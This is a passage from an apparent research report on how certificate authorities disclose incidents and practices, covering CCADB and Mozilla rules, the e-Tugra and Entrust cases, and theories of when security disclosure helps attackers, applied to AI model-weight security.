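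CCADB encourages CAs to share relevant configurations and code snippets in their public incident reports, but tells them not to disclose confidential or sensitive information.

### Questions, closure and audits

Anyone can comment on a report, and the CA must reply. CCADB lets participants use accounts that hide their names and employers, because of privacy concerns and the risk of retaliation. CA staff may post from a shared company account. If an outsider found the problem, the CA should name that person only with permission.

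Once the CA has completed every action item and answered every question, it posts a closure summary and asks for the report to be closed. The summary covers the incident, its causes, the repairs and any continuing commitments. A Bugzilla moderator then makes a final call for comments before closing the report. CCADB encourages the CA to report after three, six and twelve months whether the repairs are still working. If the incident recurs after closure, the CA must file a new report.

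Auditors provide some check on what the CA has written. CCADB (2026), in its general policy for CAs, requires each public audit statement to list all incidents that occurred or remained open during the audit period. It recommends, but does not require, that the auditor compare the CA's public reports with the audit evidence and state whether they describe the scope, impact and root cause fairly, and whether the repairs suit the cause. Wilson (2020), in *Policy 2.7.1*, opened discussion of listing incidents in audit reports more than five years earlier.

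CAs must also file an incident report for any qualification or non-conformity in an audit. CCADB's *Update for CA/Browser Forum F2F 67* (2026) lists this requirement among the clarifications in version 3.2. CCADB's policy also forbids labelling a non-conformity in an audit report as a "recommendation" or an "opportunity for improvement", which could otherwise let a CA avoid reporting it.

### The confidential track

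Mozilla's *CA/Vulnerability Disclosure* requires a separate confidential report of any serious vulnerability or security incident, because publishing details of an unfixed security hole could help an attacker. The CA must give notice as soon as possible, and no later than 24 hours after it identifies the problem or an outsider reports it.

The duty covers weaknesses and breaches that could seriously damage the trustworthiness of certificates. A CA need not report every security problem in unrelated parts of a large company, but it must consider whether an intruder there could move across into the CA's systems. Mozilla gives examples on both sides of the line:

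| Report within 24 hours | Ordinarily no report |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or unauthorised access to, private keys, login details, personal data or CA equipment | Failed attempts to get into the network |
| Ransomware that irrecoverably damages sensitive CA data | Malware on non-critical machines that exposes nothing sensitive |
| Confirmed advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who pursue a target over a long period | Isolated phishing attempts that staff catch in time |
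| Critical software flaws, including ones with no fix yet | Minor misconfigurations of non-critical systems |
| Faulty interfaces that could lead to a data breach | Minor, non-malicious breaches of internal policy that the CA promptly corrects |

Mozilla also exempts low-level scanning of a CA's systems and small or brief disruptions of service. Most of these exemptions apply only if the attack failed, but a CA must report any confirmed advanced persistent threat, even one that has only attempted to compromise the CA.

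The confidential report covers details that a public one might leave out: who the intruder may be, which systems they reached, how they moved from one to another, and how the incident could get worse. It must also recommend what Mozilla should do, such as blocking a particular certificate in Firefox or no longer trusting a root after a given date. The CA names a contact and describes any help from forensic specialists or the police.

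A CA keeps a report confidential by ticking a box in Bugzilla that limits access to the "CA Program Security" group. CCADB warns that leaving all the security boxes unticked makes the report public. People on the report's copy list can also read it, so Mozilla tells CAs to check that list. Mozilla may add representatives of other root programs, but the CA must still make sure that those programs receive its report.

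Secrecy is meant to be temporary. CCADB's rules require the CA, once it has mitigated the risk, to either file a new public report or ask for the confidential one to become public. Mozilla's own page calls for a separate public report containing only sanitised information that the CA has reviewed and approved. The CA decides what outsiders eventually read, although root programs that have seen the original could spot a misleading omission.

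Neither set of rules gives a time limit for "once mitigated". In *Vulnurability Disclosure* [sic] (2024), Amir Omidi asked Mozilla to consider a limited period of secrecy, after which reports would become public. He argued that other CAs could learn from the response and might recognise the same pattern of attack, and that third parties could check the repairs. Mike Shaver replied that Mozilla had historically kept security bugs private only while publishing them would cause harm. He wasn't sure how to apply this to CAs, since he could think of little public harm from people knowing that a company had suffered a breach. Mozilla's page still sets no time limit.

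Omidi also doubted that CAs should judge for themselves whether a breach is significant enough to report. He wrote that a few had recently claimed "no security impact" before investigating properly. His example was a reported data breach at Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company that also runs a CA. Wilson said that the company had not disclosed the attack to Mozilla but that the press account gave too little detail to show whether it affected the CA. Two days after the thread began, Li-Chun Chen of Chunghwa Telecom wrote that the CA's systems were separate and unaffected. If so, the company had no duty to report, but outsiders had only its statement to rely on.

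It is also unclear when a CA must publicly report a breach that broke a rule. Mozilla describes the confidential report as additional to the public one, which suggests that the CA owes a public report within 72 hours. But CCADB's instructions for sensitive incidents put the public report after mitigation. A cautious CA could satisfy both by publishing a preliminary report that names the broken rule and omits the weakness.

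### How reports succeed and fail

Mozilla recommends several reports to other CAs as examples. It praises the timeline in a Let's Encrypt report about blocking compromised keys in a way that departed from its own CP/CPS. The timeline covers all the changes in policy, process and software that contributed, and marks when the incident began and ended. In a report about faulty checks on internet addresses, Google's CA, Google Trust Services, explained how it had failed to detect many of the contributing factors. HARICA, a Greek CA, asked "why" repeatedly to find the cause of a fault in its certificate status service after a software upgrade. These examples predate the current template, and none is about an intruder.

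A report by the Turkish CA e-Tugra did concern a security breach, and Mozilla judged it inadequate. In November 2022 the security researcher Ian Carroll reported that he had been able to log in to e-Tugra's internal systems. Some administrative tools still had their default passwords, and e-Tugra had left internal applications exposed without proper access controls. He could explore its email and document storage, which held customers' personal information. The table compares e-Tugra's disclosures with the objections in *Review of e-Tugra's Inclusion in Mozilla’s Root Store* (Wilson, 2023). Its headings come from today's template, which didn't exist at the time.

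| Part | What e-Tugra supplied | Mozilla's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Carroll had opened only three documents; no sensitive information had leaked | 568,647 emails and 251,230 documents were accessible, including password resets and confirmation codes |
| Timeline | One entry for the period before November 2022: on 10 October an internal application became reachable from the internet | Mozilla had asked for the events leading up to the breach |
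| Root causes | No full analysis | No explanation of what had changed to prevent a repeat |
| Action items | Penetration tests, to start on 18 November 2022 | First information arrived on 2 April 2023, as a few brief statements |
| Answers to questions | "No connection" between the exposed application and CA systems, then a "one-way flow" | Inconsistent, and in places contradictory |

Even if Carroll opened only three documents, he had access to hundreds of thousands. The second number matters more to the people whose information e-Tugra held, because an earlier intruder with the same access might have read many more. Kurt Seifried raised this possibility in the discussion and asked what forensic work e-Tugra had done to restore its systems to a known good state.

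e-Tugra did disclose some weaknesses, among them outdated third-party software and a flaw in file uploads on its support portal. Its representative, Israr Ahmed, maintained that it had concealed nothing. He said the exposed application had no effect on certificates, since another CA, SSL.com, validated the ordinary certificates that e-Tugra resold. He offered to give further evidence to auditors. Wilson answered that the password-reset function could have been compromised with information from the exposed log.

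Mozilla announced in July 2023 that it would remove e-Tugra's roots. Wilson wrote that the security holes alone might not have led to that decision, but that e-Tugra's poor responses had made matters worse.

It can be difficult to decide how much of a penetration test to publish. Mozilla's guidance would now ordinarily keep penetration test reports out of even the confidential detailed controls reports, so e-Tugra had some reason not to post the full results. But the executive summaries it released contained too little for Mozilla to judge whether its security had improved. A useful summary would probably have included the scope of the tests, the number of problems at each level of severity and which ones e-Tugra had fixed, without explaining how to exploit them.

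### How the two tracks arose

By 2018, CAs were posting incident reports with dated timelines on Mozilla's mailing list. In July 2023 Clint Wilson of Apple asked on behalf of CCADB's steering committee how to improve the reports (*Request for Input*). Two weeks later Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt proposed most of the features described above, including a fixed template, the section on lessons learned, the entry for luck and the labels on action items. He drew on the reviews that software engineers write after an outage.

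Gable wrote that posting a public report was "nerve-wracking" even at Let's Encrypt, which cultivates blamelessness internally, because a root program could remove a CA for having too many incidents. Antonios Chariton added that an honest company that reports everything is usually punished, while rivals that hide their failures are not. He wanted root programs to favour CAs that learn from their mistakes over those that conceal them, and suggested judging reports by their quality and candour. CCADB adopted many of Gable's suggestions in October 2023, along with the 72-hour deadline.

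In November 2024, *Further Improving the CCADB Incident Reporting Guidelines (FEEDBACK REQUESTED)* (Dickson, 2024) set out the steering committee's proposals for better reports, which became version 3.0. Sandy Balzer of the CA SwissSign feared that lawyers might write the reports, and argued that industries such as aviation get quicker reports by keeping the first filing simple. Shaver replied that aviation's emphasis on investigation and on checking repairs was a reason for more rigour. Balzer answered that more detail would give readers more to misinterpret, and suggested that experts assess incidents before publication, as in aviation. Version 3.0 took effect on 1 March 2025 with a revised template, and CCADB kept immediate publication and a summary of commitments. Also in November 2024, *MRSP 3.0* (Wilson, 2024) proposed replacing most of Mozilla's own incident rules with a reference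 to CCADB's, because small differences between the two were causing confusion.

The idea of a confidential track predates the e-Tugra breach. A clause proposed for version 2.5 of Mozilla's policy, whose release Mozilla (2017) announced that September, would have required a restricted report for changes made because of a security concern, such as the compromise of a root. Mozilla's current policy contains a similar duty for intermediate certificates revoked for security reasons. The general duty to report serious vulnerabilities and breaches came later, and the question is whether the e-Tugra breach prompted it.

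The e-Tugra breach probably added urgency to Mozilla's rule on reporting CA security incidents and may have prompted it, though the timing doesn't prove that. During the discussion of the breach in late 2022, Ryan Hurst asked Mozilla to establish a clear protocol for handling security incidents. On 31 May 2023, *Policy 2.9* (Wilson, 2023) listed requirements for reporting them among the changes to consider for the next version of Mozilla's policy. Wilson proposed wording in *MRSP 2.9* (Wilson, 2023) on 11 July, the day he announced the removal of e-Tugra's roots. The rule took effect on 1 September. Mozilla's announcement explained the change only as a way to enable a swift response to security concerns and didn't mention e-Tugra.

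The confidential track was little used at first. In May 2024, more than eight months after the rule took effect, Wilson told Omidi that Mozilla had no experience yet by which to judge whether the track worked.

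## Has public disclosure improved certificate authorities, and what gives it force?

Public disclosure has helped people find CAs' mistakes and given browser makers grounds for dropping CAs that kept making them. It is harder to tell whether disclosure has made CAs safer. Most of the mistakes outsiders catch involve certificates, which are public, and very few involve the protection of keys.

### Studies of known incidents

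In 2019 Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)*, reviewed more than 1,300 Bugzilla entries and kept only those with enough evidence that a CA, or a company connected with one, was at fault. They added some cases from browser makers' blogs and other sources they trusted, for a total of 379 incidents, nearly all from 2008 to early 2019. For each, they recorded what went wrong, why, and whether the CA had reported it. The table shows some of the incident types. A rogue certificate is one that a CA issued to someone with no right to it.

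| Type of incident | Number | Reported by the CA itself |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate fields that broke the Baseline Requirements | 146 | 34 |
| Faults in the services that publish revocations | 39 | 6 |
| Audit reports that were wrong, misleading, late or missing | 25 | 1 |
| Possible issuance of rogue certificates | 18 | 5 |
| Rogue certificates | 12 | 0 |
| A CA, reseller or other related company hacked | 11 | 3 |
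| All types, including those not shown | 379 | 67 |

CAs reported about 18% of the incidents themselves. Of the 77 root CAs and auditors in the sample, 19 had more than three incidents each and never reported one unprompted.

These figures come from a period when, according to Serrano and colleagues, incident reports were not mandatory. CCADB's 72-hour deadline dates only from October 2023. The newer *PKI incident reporting trends what can we learn from community reporting* (2025), by a group including Camp, Abbott and Blasio, draws on 597 Bugzilla reports, but its data stops at December 2021. So neither study can show whether the deadline has made CAs more forthcoming.

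Most of the causes Serrano and colleagues identified were mundane. Software bugs accounted for 24% of incidents, and misunderstanding or ignorance of a rule for 18%. Poor security controls caused 4%. In another 14%, the researchers judged that the CA knew the rule but put its business first, for example by backdating certificates to get round a ban on an obsolete algorithm. CAs did this while anyone could read and add to the bug tracker, so publicity alone did not deter them.

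The number of incidents rose steeply in the later years of the sample. Serrano and colleagues take this as a sign of chronic difficulties at CAs, but better detection could also explain it. By then CAs were recording certificates in Certificate Transparency logs, and researchers had written free programs, called linters, that check certificates against the rules. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the logs encouraged CAs to report faulty fields. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who built one of the linters and found that the issuing of faulty certificates had dropped abruptly, although some small CAs still made errors at an alarming rate.

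Reported incidents can increase while errors become rarer. The fall in errors is probably the best evidence that public scrutiny improved certificate authorities, but it concerns public certificates that a machine can check. It doesn't show that practice statements or incident reports had the same effect on staff access or key storage.

### Mozilla's counts since 2024

Mozilla regularly briefs the CA/Browser Forum on incidents. *Mozilla News* (Wilson, 2025) covered about 150 incidents that had been open at some point between October 2024 and March 2025. Wilson's later *Mozilla News* briefings, from October 2025 and March 2026, gave totals of 50 and 75 without stating a period. The table groups Mozilla's categories.

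| Type | October 2024 to March 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty issuance of certificates | 60 | 3 | 17 |
| Late revocation of customers' certificates | 26 | 2 | 3 |
| Failures to follow policy or stated practice | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| Faults in publishing revocations | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Audit delays, failures and findings | 11 | 31 | 21 |
| Late or missing disclosures | 8 | 1 | 14 |
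| Uncategorised | 5 | none listed | 5 |

The drop from 60 faulty issuances to 3 isn't evidence of progress, because the first column covers almost six months and the others appear to be snapshots. A few CAs can also change the totals a great deal. All 31 audit findings in October 2025 came from two CAs, PKIoverheid and SwissSign. The counts also aren't adjusted for how many certificates each CA issues or how many rules it has to follow.

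Like Mozilla's 2023 count, the table has no category for break-ins or stolen keys. Such an event could appear under another category or in a confidential report, so the table provides almost no evidence of how well CAs protect keys.

Mozilla's notes on causes are more informative than its totals. Wilson's *Mozilla News* of June 2025 reviewed roughly 160 incidents from the previous year and listed repairs that CAs had made. Some had replaced manual steps with automatic checks before issuance, and others had built systems to route complaints about bad certificates to the right staff. By March 2026 Wilson saw a shift from manual mistakes to faults in how CAs had designed or configured their automation. This suggests that CAs fix the problems they report, although Wilson did not measure the shift and the new systems have introduced new errors.

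### What disclosure detects and deters

Outsiders are best at detecting errors that leave a public trace, such as an expired revocation list or a certificate that does not match its CPS. In June 2025, Jeremy Rowley, a participant on Mozilla's policy forum, counted roughly 26 incidents from the previous year that involved a CPS or a related document. The problems included outdated text, conflicting statements and contact addresses that did not work. He noted that many breaches of a CPS also break the Baseline Requirements, so it is hard to tell how many incidents came to light only because the CA had published a promise.

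Catching failures inside a CA is left to its auditors, but audits are not a complete safeguard. DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, had passed audits but hid its 2011 breach for weeks, until someone used a rogue google.com certificate to intercept the traffic of Iranian internet users. *The Threat Landscape of PKI* describes the attack.

Audits now bring internal lapses into public view because CAs must file an incident report for each adverse finding. That may be why audit findings are the largest category in Mozilla's two most recent counts. This public exposure is a strength of the combined system of published promises, outside auditors and compulsory reports, since an unaudited CPS would not achieve it.

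Deterrence is harder to show, since nobody records the lapses that a CA avoided. *Results of 2025 Roundtable Discussion* (Wilson, 2025) reports remarks, without names, from a 43-person roundtable that Mozilla held in May 2025. One participant argued that having to revoke certificates helps compliance staff get money and attention from managers, and that a CA would have less reason to change if it could deal with an error by filing a report in 15 minutes. The argument is plausible, but it concerns the burden of revocation more than the embarrassment of a public report.

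### The sanction

Public websites have little use for certificates that browsers reject, and a CA cannot make up for losing the main browsers by selling to someone else, so root programs have great power over CAs. Serrano and colleagues reported that the five leading browsers had a combined desktop share above 96% in January 2019, and that all the root programs they examined reserved the right to drop a CA at their own discretion.

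Root programs have milder options than immediate removal. A browser can keep accepting certificates that a CA issued before a certain date and reject later ones. Websites keep working until their existing certificates expire, which gives their owners time to switch to another CA. The CA loses most of its value as a seller of website certificates, but the public hardly notices. The threat of distrust is more credible because a root program can carry it out without breaking thousands of websites.

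In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new website certificates from Entrust, a long-established certificate authority, later that year. Mozilla announced a similar decision for Firefox the following month. Google cited several years of public incident reports, in which it saw repeated compliance failures and promises of improvement that Entrust had not kept.

The public record was essential to that case. If a failure recurs, anyone can look up the repairs the CA promised in its earlier report and ask what happened to them. A single incident may be an honest mistake, but repeated reports of the same promise and the same failure are much harder to excuse. A root program relying on private correspondence could reach the same conclusion, but outsiders would have to take its word for it.

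In the sample collected by Serrano and colleagues, Entrust had reported six of its eight incidents itself, the joint highest rate of any CA. Eight incidents is a small number, and the study ended five years before the decision, but this suggests that candour does not protect a CA for long if it fails to do what it said it would. It also partly answers the complaint, made by CA staff in 2023, that honest companies suffer for reporting while others hide their failures, because root programs can punish a CA for breaking its commitments rather than for reporting an incident.

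In August 2025, Chrome stopped trusting new website certificates from two more CAs, Chunghwa Telecom and the Hungarian CA NetLock. Google again cited their failure to keep commitments made in public incident reports.

Removals in 2026 need more careful reading. Wilson listed 33 changes to Mozilla's root store planned for March and April:

- 13 removals of root certificates
- 11 withdrawals of trust for websites
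- 8 withdrawals of trust for email
- one date-based rejection of new website certificates

The list does not name the CAs or give reasons for the changes. Mozilla was also retiring old roots and separating those used for websites from those used for email, so many of the changes were probably routine, and they are not evidence of 33 punishments, or even 13.

Ryan Hurst's *Incident Response Done Right*, on his blog Unmitigated Risk, counts more than a dozen CAs that have lost browsers' trust since 2011, with a distrust event about every 1.23 years. He attributes over 57% of the cases at least partly to delayed or mishandled incident responses. He doesn't list the cases or explain how he classified them, so the percentage is best treated as an experienced observer's estimate. It is consistent with the cases of e-Tugra, whose poor answers Mozilla criticised in 2023, and Entrust.

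Courts can also limit the power of root programs. In 2024 a customer obtained a court order that stopped a CA from carrying out a revocation mandated by the Baseline Requirements, according to Sectigo's *From Tokyo with trust* (2025). Unmitigated Risk identifies the CA as DigiCert, which had first announced a 24-hour deadline and then extended it to five days. Since March 2025 Mozilla has required CAs' contracts to oblige customers to cooperate with revocation deadlines. This should strengthen a CA's position in court, but a judge could still block a revocation.

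Enforcement can be uneven too. Participants in Mozilla's roundtable said that similar incidents received different treatment depending on the CA, and that Mozilla's staff seldom joined discussions of individual reports. They asked root programs to commit to reviewing reports within a fixed time. Wilson's *Reflections on 2025 and Areas of Focus for 2026* (December 2025) reported that some of the resulting tasks were under way and others still needed attention.

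Matt Palmer, commenting on the roundtable afterwards, saw a stark difference between how CAs respond to questions from Chrome's official account and from ordinary community members. This is his impression, but it would be expected if CAs answer mainly because a root program might remove them. Volunteers can find errors and ask good questions, but their influence still depends on a browser maker paying attention.

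The same arrangement gives a few companies a lot of discretion. Serrano and colleagues warned of conflicts of interest, and Google, for instance, runs both a root program and a CA. Public reports also let others check whether a root program has a good reason for dropping a competitor.

### When a precise promise becomes a liability

Under section 4.9.1.1 of the Baseline Requirements, a certificate authority (CA) must revoke a certificate that does not comply with its own certificate policy or certification practice statement, even if the certificate meets every rule common to all CAs. Suppose a CA's practice statement says that its certificates contain one technical field, but they contain two, both of which the Baseline Requirements allow. The CA must correct the mismatch and replace every affected certificate, and the replacements might differ from the originals only in their dates.

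In 2025, the CPS of Microsoft, which runs a CA largely for its own services, no longer matched the certificates Microsoft was issuing because it had omitted a clause. Mike Shaver put the number of affected certificates in the millions and wrote that Microsoft would let most of them expire instead of revoking them. He objected to calling the omission a typo, since the point mattered enough for Microsoft to correct it. Rowley likewise described the incident as a question about the certificates' technical profile.

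Several roundtable participants saw such revocations as pointless. One described a "perverse incentive" for a CA never to put anything in its CPS beyond what the Baseline Requirements say. A CA that promises more and then makes a mistake may have to replace all its certificates, though it would face no consequences for the same mistake if it had promised nothing extra.

Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt gave the example of its CPS, which used to say that its certificates were valid for 90 days. They actually lasted 90 days and one second, because the technical standard counts the last second of a certificate's life as part of its validity. Let's Encrypt shortened them by a second and changed the CPS to say "less than 100 days", which is accurate but less useful. Gable did not expect Let's Encrypt to risk writing "90 days" again. He said he would prefer a precise document, but that small errors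 were too likely in one that people write by hand.

The looser wording later allowed Let's Encrypt to begin issuing some certificates that lasted only six days, which Gable confirmed would have violated the old text. Let's Encrypt announced the change publicly, but someone who read only the CPS would not have expected it.

Rowley described another way that public policies lose detail. Many CAs have extra controls, he wrote, but he would put them in a customer contract instead. If a control failed, the customer would get a credit and keep the certificate. Shaver replied that this does nothing for visitors to the customer's website, who rely on the certificate but receive no credit.

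Hurst disagreed that the penalty was the problem. He called CPs and CPSs "binding public commitments" and argued that CAs should connect them to the software that issues certificates, so that a mismatch blocks issuance. Shaver added that a CA should leave out of its CPS any statement that does not matter to people who rely on certificates. Palmer preferred a loose statement to a precise one that is wrong, because a reader who knows something is uncertain can take precautions.

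Two proposals offered a middle course. A roundtable participant suggested that a CA add a note to its CPS describing the discrepancy and keep it there until the last affected certificate expired. Rowley proposed dividing the document into three parts: how the CA meets its requirements, the technical content of its certificates, and further description of its operations. An error in any part would require a public incident report, but an error in the third would not require revocation. CAs might, however, move awkward commitments into the third part.

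It is hard to say how large the problem is. Shaver passed on a figure from an unnamed source that, excluding Microsoft's case, CAs had revoked fewer than 50,000 certificates in three years for errors that violated only a CPS. He had not done the analysis himself, but Rowley thought the number sounded about right and added that most CPS errors do not require revocation. The count may understate the effect on drafting, because it leaves out CAs that write vaguely to avoid the risk of revocation.

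Rowley also used an AI system to compare three CPSs with the Baseline Requirements. By its estimate, about 70% of Sectigo's text was nearly identical to the requirements, and about 80% of DigiCert's overlapped with them. Let's Encrypt's document overlapped with each of the other two by about 77%. Rowley had not fully checked the results, and Hurst doubted them because language models often make errors on legal texts. Hurst also pointed out that CAs with similar documents can behave very differently if, for example, one blocks faulty certificates automatically and another relies on quarterly manual checks. The exercise compared only documents, so it could not show whether any CA followed its own CPS.

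Mozilla responded in version 3.1 of its policy by making vagueness a breach too. Wilson cited the concerns raised at the roundtable when he opened the discussion in April 2026. Gable had written that a CA faced no consequences for an under-specified CPS, which will no longer be true once the new documentation rules apply in full.

The CAs asked to delay those rules until July 2027, and Wilson agreed. Their request makes sense because a mistake in a more detailed CPS can force a mass revocation. Wilson also rewrote the section on outside documents after Trevoli Ponds-White asked whether CAs would have to copy their customer agreements into the CPS. CAs can refer to such documents instead, but the documents must be public if readers need them to understand the CA's practices.

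Mozilla has also considered softening the penalty. The action items Wilson published with the roundtable's results included a policy on when a CPS error does not require revocation, especially if the certificates meet the Baseline Requirements. Mozilla's October 2025 briefing suggested a smaller change, in which CAs would still have to revoke the certificates but would label minor compliance cases, including many mass revocations, as "superseded", so that browsers can tell them from cases involving a stolen key. Shorter certificate lifetimes and automatic renewal should make revocation less disruptive, and are probably a better solution than weakening the promise.

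The revocation penalty applies only to certificates. If an AI developer misstated how often it reviews access to its weights, it would have nothing to revoke, so it could correct the statement and report the lapse much more easily. It might still write vaguely for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits.

### Has a CPS or an incident report helped an attacker?

Serrano and colleagues' 2019 list of causes has no category for attacks that used a CA's own publications, and Mozilla's briefings describe no such attack. Serrano and colleagues attributed ten of the 11 hacks in their study to poor security controls and one to inadequate checks on an applicant. They found that the causes were generally known and predictable. The researcher who got into e-Tugra's systems did not need a practice statement either.

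This silence is weak evidence. The researchers did not try to find out what attackers had read, and anyone can download a CPS without leaving a trace that shows whether they are a thief or an auditor. CCADB's incident template has no question about it either. CAs themselves reported only three of the 11 hacks, so there may be others that nobody has disclosed.

The roundtable offers slightly better evidence, because CAs there had good reason to mention any harm from detailed CPSs and could speak without being named. Mozilla's summary records complaints about revocation, paperwork and anonymous questioners, but none that a published CPS had helped an intruder. If CAs had known of a clear case, someone would probably have raised it.

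Even so, it would only show that the amount of detail CAs published up to 2025 had not caused obvious harm. Much of what they published repeated the Baseline Requirements, which attackers could already read. The more specific statements that Mozilla will require from July 2027 will be a better test of whether detailed disclosure causes harm.

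## When does publishing security detail help an attacker?

Publishing a fact about a defence helps an attacker if he could not easily have learned it himself and if it stays true long enough for him to use it. A strong defence still works when the attacker knows its design, but he can exploit an unfixed weakness as soon as he learns of it. The record of certificate authorities contains no clear case of a practice statement that helped an intruder, though nobody has looked systematically. Most guidance therefore has to come from theory and from studies of other kinds of disclosure.

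### Designs that survive publication

A famous early version of the idea appears in Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*, which set out six requirements for a cipher that armies could use to send messages by telegraph. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

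Under these rules, only the key has to be secret. An army that loses its cipher manual in a retreat can keep using the same cipher, and if it loses a key, it can pick another. If the army had relied on the enemy not knowing how the cipher worked, losing the manual would force it to design a new cipher and teach it to every operator.

Kerckhoffs told cipher designers to plan as if the enemy already knew the system, but he did not tell armies to publish their ciphers. An army could follow his advice and still keep the manual locked up as an extra obstacle. By his principle, a good design can withstand publication, but that is not a reason to publish it.

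In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argued for "open design", the principle that a protection mechanism should rely on an attacker's lack of a key or password and not on his ignorance of how it works. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and a sceptical user can check that it suits his needs. They also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, traces their list of principles to a 1974 article in which Saltzer described five principles behind Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once.

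Both arguments concern the design of a mechanism, but an organisation can run a sound design badly. An organisation can safely reveal that its tools use passwords, but the Turkish CA e-Tugra had left default passwords on some of its tools. If it had announced this before changing them, readers could have used them to log in. Kerckhoffs and Saltzer and Schroeder assume that the key is secret and that the mechanism works as its designers intended. They don't say what an organisation should publish when one of these assumptions is false.

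Some defences, such as alarms, also work partly because the attacker doesn't know about them. The principle of open design doesn't determine how much to disclose about them either.

### Swire's model

Peter Swire, an American law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, tried to work out when secrecy helps. He started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he asks how much a disclosure helps attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders by teaching them how to fix a weakness or alerting more of them to it. The answers give four situations, which Swire calls paradigms.

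| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: the fact is already widely known | Open source: outsiders find flaws and everyone gets the repair |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military and intelligence: the location of a hidden defence | Information sharing: a warning that defenders need but attackers could exploit |

Swire explained why computers and military bases usually fall in different cells by looking at how often an attacker can try. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), describes a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in. If he survives, he can tell his friends where it is, and the pit is then useless unless the owner keeps moving it. A firewall or a commercial program is like the pit after its first victim, because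 attackers can probe it repeatedly with little effort and share what they find.

Swire contrasted the pit with a hidden camera. Falling into a pit reveals where it is, but a burglar can walk past a camera many times without learning that it exists. Surveillance can therefore stay secret much longer than barriers can, as long as the owner keeps the pictures private.

Replying to critics on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire named three features that often distinguish attacks on computers from attacks on a military base. Attackers try many times, learn from each attempt, and communicate with each other. Attacks on an AI developer's internal network may not have all three features. A thief cannot try thousands of ways into the storage system that holds the weights as easily as he can test a program on his own computer, and a clumsy attempt may alert the staff. The network resembles the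 military base in this respect, so keeping its layout secret probably helps somewhat.

Naming the commercial products used inside the network can help an attacker. If a developer discloses which system it uses to control access, a thief can buy a copy and practise on it for months before attacking the developer's.

#### Estimating what attackers already know

Swire's model ranks the effects as high or low without quantifying them. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, thought this hid a serious difficulty. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) argued that it is hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attack, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate.

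Swire compared the open source view with the theory that stock prices already reflect all existing information. On that view, publishing a weakness gives attackers nothing new. Shostack thought that attackers need only enough information to succeed. He described three markets for security information: a public one, a restricted one in which organisations share warnings under controls, and an underground one. Nobody knows how well the underground market works. If it works well, keeping a fact out of the public market mostly inconveniences defenders and honest reviewers.

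Published detail about weight security probably helps some attackers more than others. An intelligence agency can recruit an employee or read a supplier's email, so it may already know a good deal about a developer's systems. A criminal group has fewer ways to learn about them, so it gains more from a public document. The agency still gains something, because it can read the document without the risk of discovery that comes with recruiting or hacking.

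#### Stolen chairs

Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, objected to the whole comparison with physical security. He asked Swire whether he would know if someone had hacked him that day, and then whether he would know if someone had stolen his chair (Aitel 2004). Swire accepted that information, unlike a chair, can be copied, but he doubted that this changed everything about security.

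Weight theft differs considerably from the story of the pit, in which defenders learn from attacks and improve. A developer still has its weights after someone copies them, so it may not notice the theft. If it doesn't, the thief learns that his method works and the developer learns nothing.

#### Who needs to be told

According to Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire concluded that disclosure tends to help attackers but not defenders when defenders can reliably identify each other and a hierarchy can order better defences. It helps defenders more when there are many third-party users, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and nobody who can make the users act.

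An AI developer guarding its own weights is closer to the military case, because it knows who its security staff are and can tell them to fix a problem without making it public. A CA can do the same, but browser makers still require CAs to publish for the sake of accountability, so that others can check whether a CA has done enough to protect the people who rely on it.

Swire's 2001 draft gives an economic version of this argument. He expected companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and thought that organisations that don't compete in a market, particularly government agencies, have strong incentives to do the same. AI developers do compete for customers, but a customer choosing a chatbot can hardly compare how well two companies guard their weights, so competition probably puts little pressure on them to guard the weights well. Publishing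 would help defence mainly by adding that pressure, and this benefit would be slower and harder to measure than the benefit of a software repair.

### What studies of disclosure have found

The strongest evidence that attackers use published security information concerns flaws in software. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure, in which the discoverer of a flaw tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the discoverer first tells the software's maker or security companies, giving them a head start on a repair.

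One study examined 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack, at 960 firms. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target firms, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The total number of attacks was about the same with or without full disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also stopped sooner.

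In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra attributed the earlier end of attacks under full disclosure to the behaviour of defenders. Attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so an earlier end suggests that full disclosure also made firms install countermeasures sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra presented their result as a measure of the trade-off and did not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

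The study's alerts record attempted attacks, some of which may have failed, and all the firms had intrusion detection, so they may have responded faster than firms without it. For weight security, the main limit is that the benefit in the study came from alerting many firms that they needed to protect themselves. If one developer announces an unfixed hole in its own network, attackers can still start sooner, but there may be no other defenders to warn, and the developer already knows about the hole. The trade-off Mitra and Ransbotham measured therefore becomes much less favourable to immediate publication.

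Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013), in *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, tested whether the wording of the security risks that firms list in their reports to investors was related to breaches later reported in the media. They trained a decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, which correctly matched the text to later breach announcements about 77% of the time. Firms that wrote about reducing the risk were less likely to have a breach announced. An earlier working paper of the same study describes this language as "action-oriented".

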